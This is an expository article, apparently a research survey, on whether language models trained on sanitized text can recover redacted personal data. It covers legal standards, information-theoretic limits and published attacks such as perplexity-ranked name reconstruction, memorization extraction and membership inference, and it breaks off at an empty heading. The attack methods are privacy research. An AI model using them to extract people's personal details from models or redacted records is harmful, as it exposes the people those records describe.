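# Can language models trained on sanitized data recover what sanitization removed?

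## What sanitization removes and what counts as recovery

Sanitization means removing, masking or replacing chosen information in a text before sharing it or training a language model on it. Hospitals sanitize patient notes so that researchers can study them, courts sanitize rulings before publishing them, and companies remove customer details before processing text further. A language model learns to predict words from a large body of text, its training corpus. Because it learns which words tend to occur together, it can sometimes infer a missing word from the words around it or from something it learned elsewhere. How often this happens depends on what the sanitizer removed and on what counts as recovery.

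Most sanitization targets personally identifiable information (PII), the details that identify a person alone or in combination. A name or phone number can identify someone by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, district or occupation, usually can't, but several of them together may fit only one person. The invented clinical note below contains both kinds.

| Treatment | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Ruth Calloway, 52, a lighthouse keeper from Port Ansel, came to Harrow Bay Hospital on 14 March 2023 with chest pain. Her brother Tom is on 555-0139. |
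| Redacted | , 52, a lighthouse keeper from , came to on with chest pain. Her brother is on . |
| Masked | [MASK], 52, a lighthouse keeper from [MASK], came to [MASK] on [MASK] with chest pain. Her brother [MASK] is on [MASK]. |
| Tagged by type | [NAME], 52, a lighthouse keeper from [TOWN], came to [HOSPITAL] on [DATE] with chest pain. Her brother [NAME] is on [PHONE]. |
| Filled with surrogates | Helen Marsh, 52, a lighthouse keeper from Westry, came to Saint Olave Hospital on 2 June 2023 with chest pain. Her brother Paul is on 555-0174. |

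*The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) sorts the common techniques into redaction, masking and surrogates. Redaction deletes the words and often breaks the grammar. Masking leaves a placeholder that shows where something stood, and a type tag also shows what kind of thing it was. Surrogates are realistic false values that let the sentence read normally. Language researchers often call the use of surrogates pseudonymization. European law uses that word more broadly, for replacements that someone with additional data could still trace back to the person. The age, the occupation, the complaint and the existence of a brother survive in all four versions.

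### How a sanitizer works

A typical sanitizer, such as the open-source program Presidio, finds identifiers in two ways. Pattern rules catch identifiers with a fixed format, such as a phone number written as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. Names and places have no fixed format, so the program finds them with a named entity recognizer, a model trained on hand-labelled examples to tag words as a person, a place or an organization based on context. It should tag "Calloway" as a person in Ruth's note and as part of an address in "12 Calloway Street". The program then replaces each identifier it finds with a blank, a placeholder or a surrogate.

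Both methods make mistakes. In a medical record, "5/97" may be a date or a ratio. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of a social security number written partly in words, which a rule that matches nine digits will miss. Presidio also does not link different expressions that refer to the same person, so it may remove "Ruth Calloway" in one line and leave a nickname in the next. Some hospital systems partly address these problems by looking up the patient's name in the record system and searching the note for it. Good clinical sanitizers still miss a few identifiers in every hundred.

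### What the law asks for

De-identification is sanitization that aims to break the link between a record and a person, usually to meet a legal standard. In the United States, that standard comes from the health privacy law HIPAA, which covers health information that can be tied to an individual, called protected health information (PHI). HHS, the federal health department, recognizes two ways to meet the standard.

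Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year;
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
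- vehicle and device identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

There are exceptions. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages up to 89 may stay, and everyone older is grouped as "90 or older". In Ruth's note, "52" and "2023" could remain, but her brother's name would have to be removed. Doctors' names may stay. "Newark, NJ" on its own in a patient's intake notes may also stay if nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident.

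The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record gives their occupation as former president of the state university. Removing the listed identifiers would not be enough, because the occupation identifies the patient. "Lighthouse keeper" could do the same in a state with only one. But a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies about re-identification, which means matching a sanitized record to the person it describes. By that reasoning, published evidence that language models guess well would not on its own block a release.

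The other method, Expert Determination, relies on an expert's judgment instead of a list. A person with suitable statistical training must find, and document, that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small", but it gives figures showing that the risk depends heavily on which details are kept. By published estimates, date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent. HHS accepts that some risk remains under either method.

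The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts anonymous information but does not list what must be removed to make data anonymous. The European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016) define anonymous information as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The most detailed official guidance on applying that definition is a draft from July 2026, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The draft's test is whether a holder of the data could identify someone using means they are reasonably likely to use, which may include a web search, a complex analysis or a hired specialist. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

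The same data can therefore be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. If a hospital sends note excerpts to an independent research institute, the hospital must still treat them as personal data because it can look up the patients. For the institute, the excerpts may be anonymous if it has no realistic way to find out who the patients are. A note can pass either Safe Harbor or the GDPR test and fail the other, because Safe Harbor mostly concerns what the hospital removed, while the GDPR test concerns what somebody could still find out. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that de-identified notes remain personal data under UK and EU law, since they can keep dated sequences of events that fit only one patient. That is unlikely to change soon, because the EU's member states agreed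 in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data in a pending reform, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Removing details and removing subjects

HIPAA and the GDPR cover details about people, and a sanitizer that removes such details leaves the rest of each document intact. A developer can also remove a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, by dropping the documents about it from the corpus.

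A subject is harder to remove because it has no fixed form to search for. Brown and colleagues show this on a small scale with an invented exchange of text messages in which Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave Bob's message passing the news to Charlie, and Bob's question about who will have custody of the children, which never mentions a divorce. Recovery also has to be tested differently. A tester can check a model's guess at a missing town against the one right answer, but a missing subject consists of many connected facts and skills, so the tester has to ask a range of questions and see how well the model answers.

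### Why filling a gap resembles training

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the most common method, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written P(next token | all tokens before it). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across the corpus. Models such as GPT-3 learned this way. Others, such as BERT, learned by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

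A masked note closely resembles one of these exercises. Given "a lighthouse keeper from [TOWN]", a trained model can rank candidate towns, and it will rank coastal towns above inland ones even if Ruth Calloway never appeared in its training data. But in ordinary training the hidden word is available as the answer, and the model's weights are adjusted toward it, whereas a sanitized corpus no longer contains the answer. A model trained on the tagged version of Ruth's note learns that "[TOWN]" tends to follow "a lighthouse keeper from", but it cannot learn from the note that the town was Port Ansel. If the model nevertheless names Port Ansel, the information came from somewhere else.

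### Three meanings of recovery

A model recovers removed information when it produces that information, or picks it out from alternatives, more often than a fair baseline would. Reconstruction means recovering the exact value missing from a passage. Attribute inference means predicting a trait that the text never states, such as the writer's age or place of residence. Neither amounts to re-identification, because a model might correctly supply "Port Ansel" without anyone learning whose note it is. In either task, a model can reach a correct answer in three ways, and each needs its own test.

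One form of recovery is memorization, where the model repeats a stored piece of its training text. The model must have trained on the original note, on a supposedly sanitized corpus in which a copy survived, or on another document containing the same words. To check for this, a tester supplies an opening, such as "Ruth Calloway, 52, a lighthouse keeper from", and lets the model continue. Brown and colleagues describe an attack of this general kind that extracted a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The fair baseline is how often a comparable model that was not trained on the text produces the same string, which is almost never for a phone number but can be fairly often for a common first name. Membership inference is a related test that only tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If half the records shown to the tester were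 in it, guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

Inference from the prompt differs in that the model reads the sanitized note during the test. The tester asks it what belongs in the note's gaps. The model may have trained on almost anything except the original note. A fair baseline is the score from always naming the most common value, or the model's own score when the tester hides the rest of the note. Ochs and Habernal saw why a baseline is needed when they masked Czech court notices and allowed a model three guesses at each gap. Where the text held no useful clue to a person's name, the model guessed common Czech names such as Jan Novák. If the person had really been called Jan Novák, the scoring would have recorded a successful attack, although the model had inferred nothing.

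Ochs and Habernal complain more broadly that published attacks mix inference with memory. In one of their examples, researchers trained models on original documents, masked the names in those documents and asked the models to restore them. In another, a model recognized celebrities from sanitized biographies after training on their Wikipedia entries. In both cases, the model could have gotten the answer from its training data instead of inferring it from the sanitized text.

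The third possibility is that the model holds the removed fact in its weights even though it trained only on sanitized text. This condition is strict because the general web text on which most models first train must be sanitized too. The tester asks a question that points to the right person or subject without including the note or any clues from it. A correct answer would mean that the model had pieced the fact together from what remained in the corpus. For example, one training document might mention that Ruth Calloway keeps the Skerry Light, and another that the Skerry Light stands at the harbor mouth of Port Ansel. Using or combining facts seen only in training, not in the prompt, is called out-of-context reasoning.

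The EDPB's draft offers a way to set the baseline in this case. Let D be the original records, A the anonymization process, and D′ the same records without any data about one man, John Smith. If an inference about Smith works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it does not depend on his data. The same comparison can be made with language models by training one on A(D) and another on A(D′), then asking both the same question. If a model trained on Ruth's sanitized records names her town in 30 trials out of 100, and a model trained without them names it in 28, her records account for at most two of those successes, and a gap that small could be noise.

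The other 28 came from general knowledge, and the EDPB would not count them as leaks from the sanitized data. In its example, someone who reads "green is a popular colour" may guess that Connor likes green, but the sentence is not personal data about Connor. Ruth may disagree, since the model names her town more than a quarter of the time either way. Comparing the model with its twin measures how much her sanitized records revealed. But to learn whether removing the town kept it hidden, the tester has to compare those 28 successes with the score from always guessing the most common town.

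## Why removed facts can stay predictable

When a sanitizer deletes a town's name from a patient's note, it leaves details related to living there, such as jobs, journeys and illnesses. A reader who knows how these vary from place to place can infer the town. The same happens with things other than people. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model had to hide the subject of a passage about films. The model removed "Iron Man" and "Avengers" but kept "superhero movie", which still tied the passage closely to another that listed "Watchmen, Dark Knight, Avengers". GPT-4o and other models made similar cuts and failed on the same pair of passages.

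### Working backward from clues

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how likely a guess about a removed fact is, given the text that remains. Suppose a sanitizer has replaced a patient's city with [CITY] in a hospital note, and one in ten of the hospital's patients lives in a city called Norhaven. Before reading the rest of the note, a guesser should give Norhaven a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. According to the rest of the note, the patient works in a shipyard, takes a tram to appointments and lost a car in the spring floods.

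A clue's likelihood ratio is how common it is among patients from Norhaven divided by how common it is among other patients. If 8 percent of Norhaven's patients work in shipyards and 2 percent of the others do, the ratio is 4. The guesser multiplies the odds by each clue's ratio.

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds of Norhaven | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Works in a shipyard | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
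| Takes a tram | 3 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Lost a car in the floods | 5 | 60 to 9 | 87% |

The flood is the strongest clue, but alone it would raise the probability that the patient comes from Norhaven only to 36 percent. All three clues together make Norhaven likely, though about one in eight patients with these details would still come from somewhere else.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent within each group. Among Norhaven's patients, and also among the others, shipyard workers must be as likely as anyone else to take the tram or to have lost a car. That may well be false. If Norhaven's tram line runs to the shipyard, the tram may add nothing once the guesser knows about the job. Its ratio then drops to 1, and the final probability falls to 69 percent. Clues often overlap in real text, so multiplying the ratios for many of them tends to make the guesser overconfident.

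*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to sanitizers that replace sensitive words with randomly chosen ones. An attacker who knows the replacement probabilities does best by guessing the original word that is most probable given the replacement and the surrounding text. On average, the surrounding text either lowers the attacker's uncertainty or leaves it unchanged.

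A language model does not need to carry out this calculation explicitly, but it has to learn the ratios from text that names the cities. If every city name in the notes is replaced with [CITY], the model cannot learn from them that Norhaven has a shipyard. It has to learn that from a news story, an encyclopedia entry or a note that the sanitizer missed.

A random record number, by contrast, can't be predicted from the rest of the note. Suppose the hospital's computer draws a random six-digit number for each patient. Shipyard workers are no more likely than anyone else to have the number 402718, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It is also 1 for the tram, the flood and anything else in the note, so the probability that the patient has that number stays at the prior of one in a million.

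HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code to a de-identified record so that the hospital can trace the patient later, but it relies on the code being hard to predict from the patient's other information. According to the text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the code must not be "derived from or related to information about the individual". Numbers that a hospital issues in order of arrival are easier to predict, because an admission date would narrow them to a short range.

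Birthdays are close to random numbers too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. The paper defines arbitrary facts as answers drawn independently at random, so no pattern connects them. Such facts are hard to learn even when the corpus states them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model with only its initial training will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. If a sanitizer removes every mention of a birthday, the model has roughly a one in 365 chance of guessing it.

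### A limit on what training can recover

Information theory expresses the contrast between the city and the record number as a general limit. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a patient is equally likely to come from any of 16 towns, the uncertainty about the town is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions would identify it. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. It is zero when A and B are unrelated.

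Let S be the secret, such as the patient's town. Let C be the entire sanitized corpus and M the model that comes out of training, meaning its weights. If the model trained on nothing else, then

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;C)

This is the data-processing inequality. Training is a computation on C, and no computation can add information about S that C lacked. The random starting weights and the shuffling of the documents don't change this, since neither has anything to do with the patient. The inequality does require that the secret reach the model only through C. Most models also learn from other data, such as general web text, and these data may be related to the secret as well. Calling the other data O gives the version that applies in practice:

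I(S;M) ≤ I(S;C,O)

The right-hand side is the information that the corpus and the other data give about S when someone has both.

If the right-hand side is zero, no training method or future model can beat the best guess from the prior. If it is above zero, the upper limit on guessing accuracy can be surprisingly high. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) uses Fano's inequality to link information to errors. The inequality gives the highest success rate that a given number of bits allows. With 16 equally likely towns and no information, a guesser is right 6 percent of the time. With one bit, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of up to 49 percent. A clue that rules out half the towns provides one bit but raises the rate to only 12.5 percent, while some other one-bit clues make a correct guess more likely.

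Both versions of the inequality set an upper limit on recovery, but they don't show how close a given model will come to it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted encrypted messages to illustrate the difference between what is recoverable in principle and what a reader can recover. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain ones, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. A reader with neither the key nor enough computing power learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much the data improves a reader's predictions when the reader is limited to a specified set of prediction methods. Decrypting a message increases its usable information without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

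The limit on what any model can recover from a sanitized corpus, I(S;C,O), is fixed at release, but later models can get closer to it. A hospital that tests its notes against today's models measures only what those models can extract, which may be much less than I(S;C,O), so a failed attack is weak evidence that the information is gone.

The inequality also applies only to the information in the model's weights. When someone puts a sanitized note into the prompt, the model can use that note too, so the limit becomes the information in C, O and the note together.

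### When two harmless sources combine

Outside information can make a large difference even when neither it nor the published data looks dangerous. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the example of a database that publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has also heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can calculate her height by subtracting two inches from the published average. The remark alone reveals relatively little about her height, and the averages don't mention her.

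Dwork and Naor used this idea to prove that a goal the statistician Tore Dalenius set in 1977 is generally unachievable. The goal was that nobody should learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that for practically any useful release, some outside information is harmless alone but exposes a secret when combined with the release. In their construction, the outside information contains the secret in scrambled form, and the useful content of the release is the key. They concede that an adversary with such information is "arguably contrived", and the proof does not show that such information is common. It does rule out a guarantee based on inspecting C alone, because the hospital can't inspect everything a future developer will add.

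Whether the height example counts as a leak depends on the definition. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) separates out "global information", meaning anything an analyst could predict accurately without seeing the release, using the true distribution of the population and perhaps some outside knowledge. Terry Gross's height is global information because someone who already knew how tall Lithuanian women are would not need the database to work it out. The EDPB's comparison between data with and without John Smith follows similar reasoning. The height is still predictable under either definition.

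### The paths that redaction leaves open

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, explain why clinical notes in particular keep so many clues. They draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. At the top is the patient's identity, which includes things like address and occupation. Arrows run from it to three kinds of detail:

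- sensitive details, such as date of birth and ZIP code;
- medical details, such as a diagnosis or a pregnancy;
- non-sensitive details, such as a hobby.

A patient's identity shapes three kinds of detail in the note: sensitive details such as the ZIP code, medical details such as the diagnosis, and other details such as a hobby. De-identification removes only the sensitive details. A guesser can therefore use the diagnosis or the hobby to infer something about who the patient is, and from that predict the ZIP code.

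In the paper's example, a sanitizer has removed a patient's date of birth and ZIP code, but the note still records that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. The pregnancy suggests an adult woman, and dressage, an expensive equestrian sport, suggests a wealthy neighborhood. A sanitizer that was better at finding sensitive details would not prevent either inference, because those details are already gone.

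Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is an assumption about how notes are produced. Its arrows also don't show how strong each influence is. If dressage were equally popular in every neighborhood, the graph could still include a path through hobbies, but knowing that a patient does dressage would not help predict the ZIP code. How much information the paths provide has to be measured, and the paper finds that a model predicts patients' boroughs from de-identified notes better than chance.

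### Is the conflict with usefulness unavoidable?

Jiang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the graph, that the conflict between privacy and usefulness is "structural instead of technical." Complete privacy would require cutting every path to identity, including one that runs through the medical content that makes the notes worth sharing.

Calmon and colleagues analyze mathematically how to release as much of a dataset as possible while revealing as little as possible about a secret related to it. At one extreme, the data consist of the secret plus content that is independent of it, so deleting the secret leaks nothing and removes nothing else. For example, a hospital can delete a random record number without making the diagnosis any less useful. At the other extreme, the secret completely determines the useful content. If the secret is a street address and the useful content is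 its district, any information the release gives about the district is also information about the address.

Most clinical details lie between the two. For example, a note might have 10 bits of content, 2 of which it shares with the patient's neighborhood. By the paper's bounds, any release that keeps 9 of the 10 bits must reveal at least 1 bit about the neighborhood, and the best such release reveals no more than 1.8. Keeping all 10 reveals both shared bits. Better engineering can bring the leak closer to 1 bit but not below it, so for details like these the conflict between keeping the content and hiding the neighborhood is structural.

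The paper also proves that when the data can take more distinct values than the secret, some release always conveys something about the data and nothing about the secret. Clinical notes can take vastly more forms than there are ZIP codes, so a hospital could in principle release something from its notes that reveals nothing about ZIP codes. But the theorem guarantees only that the release contains some information about the notes, which may not be information a researcher wants, and creating such a release requires knowing the exact statistical relationship between notes and ZIP codes. The theorem doesn't help a hospital share accurate diagnoses without leaking information about ZIP codes when the diagnoses themselves differ by neighborhood.

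Jiang and colleagues' claim therefore holds for attributes that the useful content predicts, such as neighborhood, age group or income, but not for arbitrary identifiers such as record numbers and most phone numbers. An attacker may still get a phone number indirectly, by predicting the patient's attributes from the note, finding a matching person in another database and reading the number there.

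### Four kinds of removed fact

These differences suggest sorting removed facts by what a model would need in order to produce them.

| Kind | Example of a removed fact | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | A randomly assigned record number | A surviving copy |
| Correlated | The home city of a shipyard worker | Clues, and knowledge of how they relate to the fact |
| Publicly known | Einstein's birthday | Other training data that state it |
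| Logically derivable | An admission date, when the note keeps the discharge date and the length of stay | The remaining facts and enough computation |

If nothing else in the data predicts a fact, a model's ability to recover it depends almost entirely on how thoroughly it was removed. With every copy gone, the model can do no better than chance, but one missed copy may be enough to give the answer. When a fact is correlated with other details, those clues remain even after every explicit mention is deleted. The model can use them to infer the fact with a probability that may be high or barely above the prior.

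If a fact is public knowledge, a model can predict it whichever other category it falls into. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary, since a model couldn't work it out from other facts about his life, but Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get it wrong because so many documents repeat it. Deleting it from one hospital's or one publisher's files wouldn't stop a model that also trains on the web from learning it.

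The remaining text fully determines a logically derivable fact, unlike one that is only correlated with it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make a related distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic, and find no statistical reason for training to produce errors on the systematic ones. Whether a model can recover a derivable fact depends on how much computation the derivation takes. Subtracting five days from a discharge date takes one step, while decrypting a message without its key may be infeasible even though the answer is fully determined. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules alone, so the absence of human games from its training data did not prevent it from learning to play well.

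A single identifier can fall under several kinds at once. Ruth Calloway's sanitized note may keep her age, 52, and the year of her visit, 2023. She was then born in 1970 or 1971, but the day and month of her birth remain arbitrary. Her town is correlated with her work as a lighthouse keeper, but it would be publicly known if a newspaper had profiled her and the model had trained on the article. If the corpus instead contains the two documents that together place her lighthouse in Port Ansel, her town is close to derivable, and the only remaining doubt is whether she lives near her work.

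## Tests of models trained on scrubbed text

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) tested whether sanitization keeps a model from learning names. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on the original text and another on sanitized text, then attacked both in the same way. Their sanitizer masked whatever an automatic tagger recognized as personal, a method machine-learning researchers usually call scrubbing. Scrubbing stopped almost every attempt to get names out of the model, but an attacker could still tell fairly well which sentences the model had trained on.

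### How the attacks work

Lukas and colleagues took GPT-2 models already trained on 40 gigabytes of web text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on smaller collections. The main collection held more than 118,000 short records from the European Court of Human Rights, each giving one fact from a case. About a quarter of the records named somebody. The scrubber used taggers from two software packages, Flair and Presidio, to replace 21 kinds of detail, including names, dates, places and sums of money, with [MASK].

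The attacker in these tests never sees the model's weights. They can only send it text and read the probability it gives to each possible next token. The attacks differ in what else the attacker knows:

- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the documents. They let the model write several million tokens of text and collect the names that appear.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a masked sentence from the training text and must supply a missing name.
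- In candidate choice, which the paper calls inference, the attacker has the masked sentence and a list of names that includes the right one.

Reconstruction is awkward with GPT-2 because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. Suppose the masked sentence is "Police in [MASK] arrested [MASK], who spent nine days in a cell", and the attacker wants the name. An earlier method would have the model continue from "arrested" and take whatever name came out, ignoring the nine days in the cell. Lukas and colleagues added a ranking step that uses the whole sentence:

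1. A public model that can read in both directions fills the other gap, perhaps with "Izmir".
2. The model under attack continues "Police in Izmir arrested" many times, and the attacker collects 64 candidate names from its answers.
3. The attacker puts each name into the gap and calculates the perplexity of the complete sentence.
4. The name that gives the lowest perplexity is the guess.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

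exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | all tokens before it))

A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. If the model trained on this sentence with the name Kemal Aydin in it, the words about the cell should be easier to predict after "Kemal Aydin" than after another name. On the court cases, ranking the candidates raised the reconstruction success rate from 6 to 18 percent. Most of the remaining failures happened because the right name was not among the candidates. When it was, the ranking picked it about 70 percent of the time.

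### Results on the court cases

The table gives results for GPT-2-Large, which has 774 million weights and is tiny by 2026 standards. The last two columns involve differential privacy, which changes the training procedure instead of the text.

| Measure | Untreated | Scrubbed | Differentially private | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training names extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
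| Right choice among 100 names | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new cases | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Guessing at random from 100 names is right 1 percent of the time, so the scrubbed model gave the attacker no help. With the untreated model, the attacker picked the right name 70 percent of the time from 100 names and 51 percent of the time from 500.

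For membership inference, the attacker trains substitute models, called shadow models, on similar documents. If a sentence has a much lower perplexity under the target model than under the shadow models, the target probably trained on it. The AUC is the probability that this comparison ranks a random training sentence above a random sentence from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

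Scrubbing lowered the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.82. The average record in the court cases is 88 tokens long, and the average name is 4 tokens. Even with dates and places masked too, much of the wording remains for the model to memorize and the attacker to recognize.

Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity on unseen cases from 9 to 16. Much of that increase comes from withholding names at all. When Lukas and colleagues used the model trained on unscrubbed text and masked personal details only in its output, perplexity was already 14.

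### What differential privacy protects

Differentially private training limits how far any one record can move the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise to the change. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For any set of possible results O, the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A small ε means that the trained model would have come out much the same without any one record. Lukas and colleagues used an ε of 8, similar to the values Apple and Google have used in their products, and set δ to one divided by the number of records. In theory this guarantee is weak, because it allows a result to be almost 3,000 (e^8) times as likely with the record as without it. The measured protection was much stronger. Membership inference fell to chance, and the model never leaked a name that had appeared only once in the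 training text.

Names that appeared more often did sometimes leak, which explains the 8 percent in candidate choice. The guarantee covers one record at a time, and the average name in the court cases appeared almost five times. For a name in two records, the factor e^8 becomes e^16, or about nine million. Lukas and colleagues distinguish hiding who contributed a text from hiding whom it is about. If several colleagues mention Jane Doe's cancer in their emails, differential privacy can hide that any one of them wrote about it while the model still learns that she has cancer.

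Scrubbing has the opposite strengths. It removes Jane Doe's name from every email, however many there are, as long as the tagger recognizes it each time. But it does little to hide that a particular email was in the training text.

### What the zeros leave out

The same taggers that scrubbed the court cases also decided which names counted in the scoring. If they overlooked a defendant called Aysel, her name stayed in the scrubbed text, where the model could memorize it. Her name was also missing from the scoring list, so the test could not record a leak when the model produced it. Such misses are common. Lukas and colleagues cite a benchmark of hand-labelled court cases on which a tagger found between 84 and 93 percent of the identifiers after training on the human labels and 77 percent without them.

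The zeros are therefore evidence only about names that the scrubber caught, and for those names they agree with the limit from information theory. An ordinary scrubbed corpus may still contain names that the scrubber missed, and the paper concludes that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

Lukas and colleagues also excluded every name that GPT-2 could already produce or guess before fine-tuning. This kept the test from counting general knowledge as memory of the private documents. It also excluded names that could be inferred from the sentence itself, as in their example of an email whose writer greets [MASK] and then praises the homepage johndoe.com.

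But the exclusion also removes the cases in which scrubbing is most likely to fail. Suppose a test has 1,000 masked names and drops the 50 that the original GPT-2 can guess from general knowledge or the surrounding words. If the scrubbed model gets none of the remaining 950, it scores 0 percent, although it may still be able to guess the 50 that were dropped. Like the EDPB's comparison of data with and without John Smith, the test measures what the private documents added, so a court couldn't use it to find out how many of the names it had masked a reader could fill in with a language model.

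Some of the zeros probably also have a more mundane cause. In extraction and reconstruction, the candidate names come from text the model generates. A model trained on text with [MASK] in place of names will tend to write [MASK] there too, which leaves the attacker with few names to rank, regardless of what the weights contain. Candidate choice avoids this problem because the attacker supplies the names, so its 1 percent is the most informative figure in the scrubbed column.

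### Larger models since 2023

Later researchers have attacked much larger models, often using the same court cases, but mostly after training them on the original text. *LLM-PBE* (2024) tested Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on details that occur only once in the court cases. Given the words before a name, the model supplied the right name 0.8 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 10.4 percent afterward. The rate rose from 2.6 to 19.2 percent for places and from 0.3 to 6.7 percent for dates.

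The same work also checked whether models were guessing addresses. It tested several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on real company emails from their training data and on made-up emails that were not in that data. Larger models completed more of the real addresses. On the made-up emails, the success rate was zero in most cases, so the models had memorized the real addresses rather than guessed them.

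Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, recovered more from the masked copy of a document. They told the model to repeat the masked text and fill in the masks, then ranked the answers by how much better each one fitted under the fine-tuned model than under its public base model. On the court cases, they recovered 25.7 percent of the masked details from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The ranking method of Lukas and colleagues recovered 13.2 percent from the same model, so much of the gain came from the better attack.

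Meng and colleagues trained their models on the original documents, and only the attacker's copy was masked. Their warning that "scrubbed training data is not safe" therefore concerns the danger of publishing a masked dataset alongside a model trained on the originals. A developer who trains only on the masked version faces a different risk, which their figures don't measure.

Public court cases have another drawback as test data, since a large model may have been trained on web copies of them before fine-tuning. To avoid this, Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, took medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave each questioner a made-up name, birth date, email address and city, and wrote follow-up conversations that used those details. They attacked each model before and after fine-tuning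 and calculated the difference between the two scores.

In the test on medical conversations, the attacker had a person's name and a redacted copy of their record, and could make 50 guesses. The guesses from Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, included the right city 8 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 23 percent afterward. The rates for birth dates were 0 and 2.6 percent. The model reached 8 percent for cities by guessing alone, even though Furukawa and Oprea had excluded New York and Los Angeles because it named them for nearly everyone.

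The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the model's size. When the attacker knew the person's symptoms and could make five guesses at an email address, fine-tuning raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model and 13.8 points for one twice as large. It made almost no difference for a 3-billion-weight version.

Furukawa and Oprea also trained models on a version of the conversations scrubbed with Presidio. They measured what Presidio missed and what was lost by scrubbing, but not how many details an attacker could reconstruct from these models. Presidio caught every email address and 99 percent of phone numbers, but only 62 percent of places, so more than a third of the mentions of places would have been left for a model to memorize. Only 13 percent of the things it masked as dates were dates. Many of the others were medication doses and ZIP codes.

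The models trained on scrubbed text did nearly as well as the others on ordinary measures. In the medical conversations, perplexity rose only from 2.37 to 2.47. But when a task required personal details, such as correcting an email that contained the user's phone number, 36 percent of replies in the medical test and 15 percent in the legal test contained placeholders. The models had learned to write placeholders even when the real detail was in the prompt, which makes it more plausible that the same behavior contributed to the zeros for GPT-2. The GPT-2 results are still the clearest figures on reconstruction after scrubbed training.

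### False names in hospital notes

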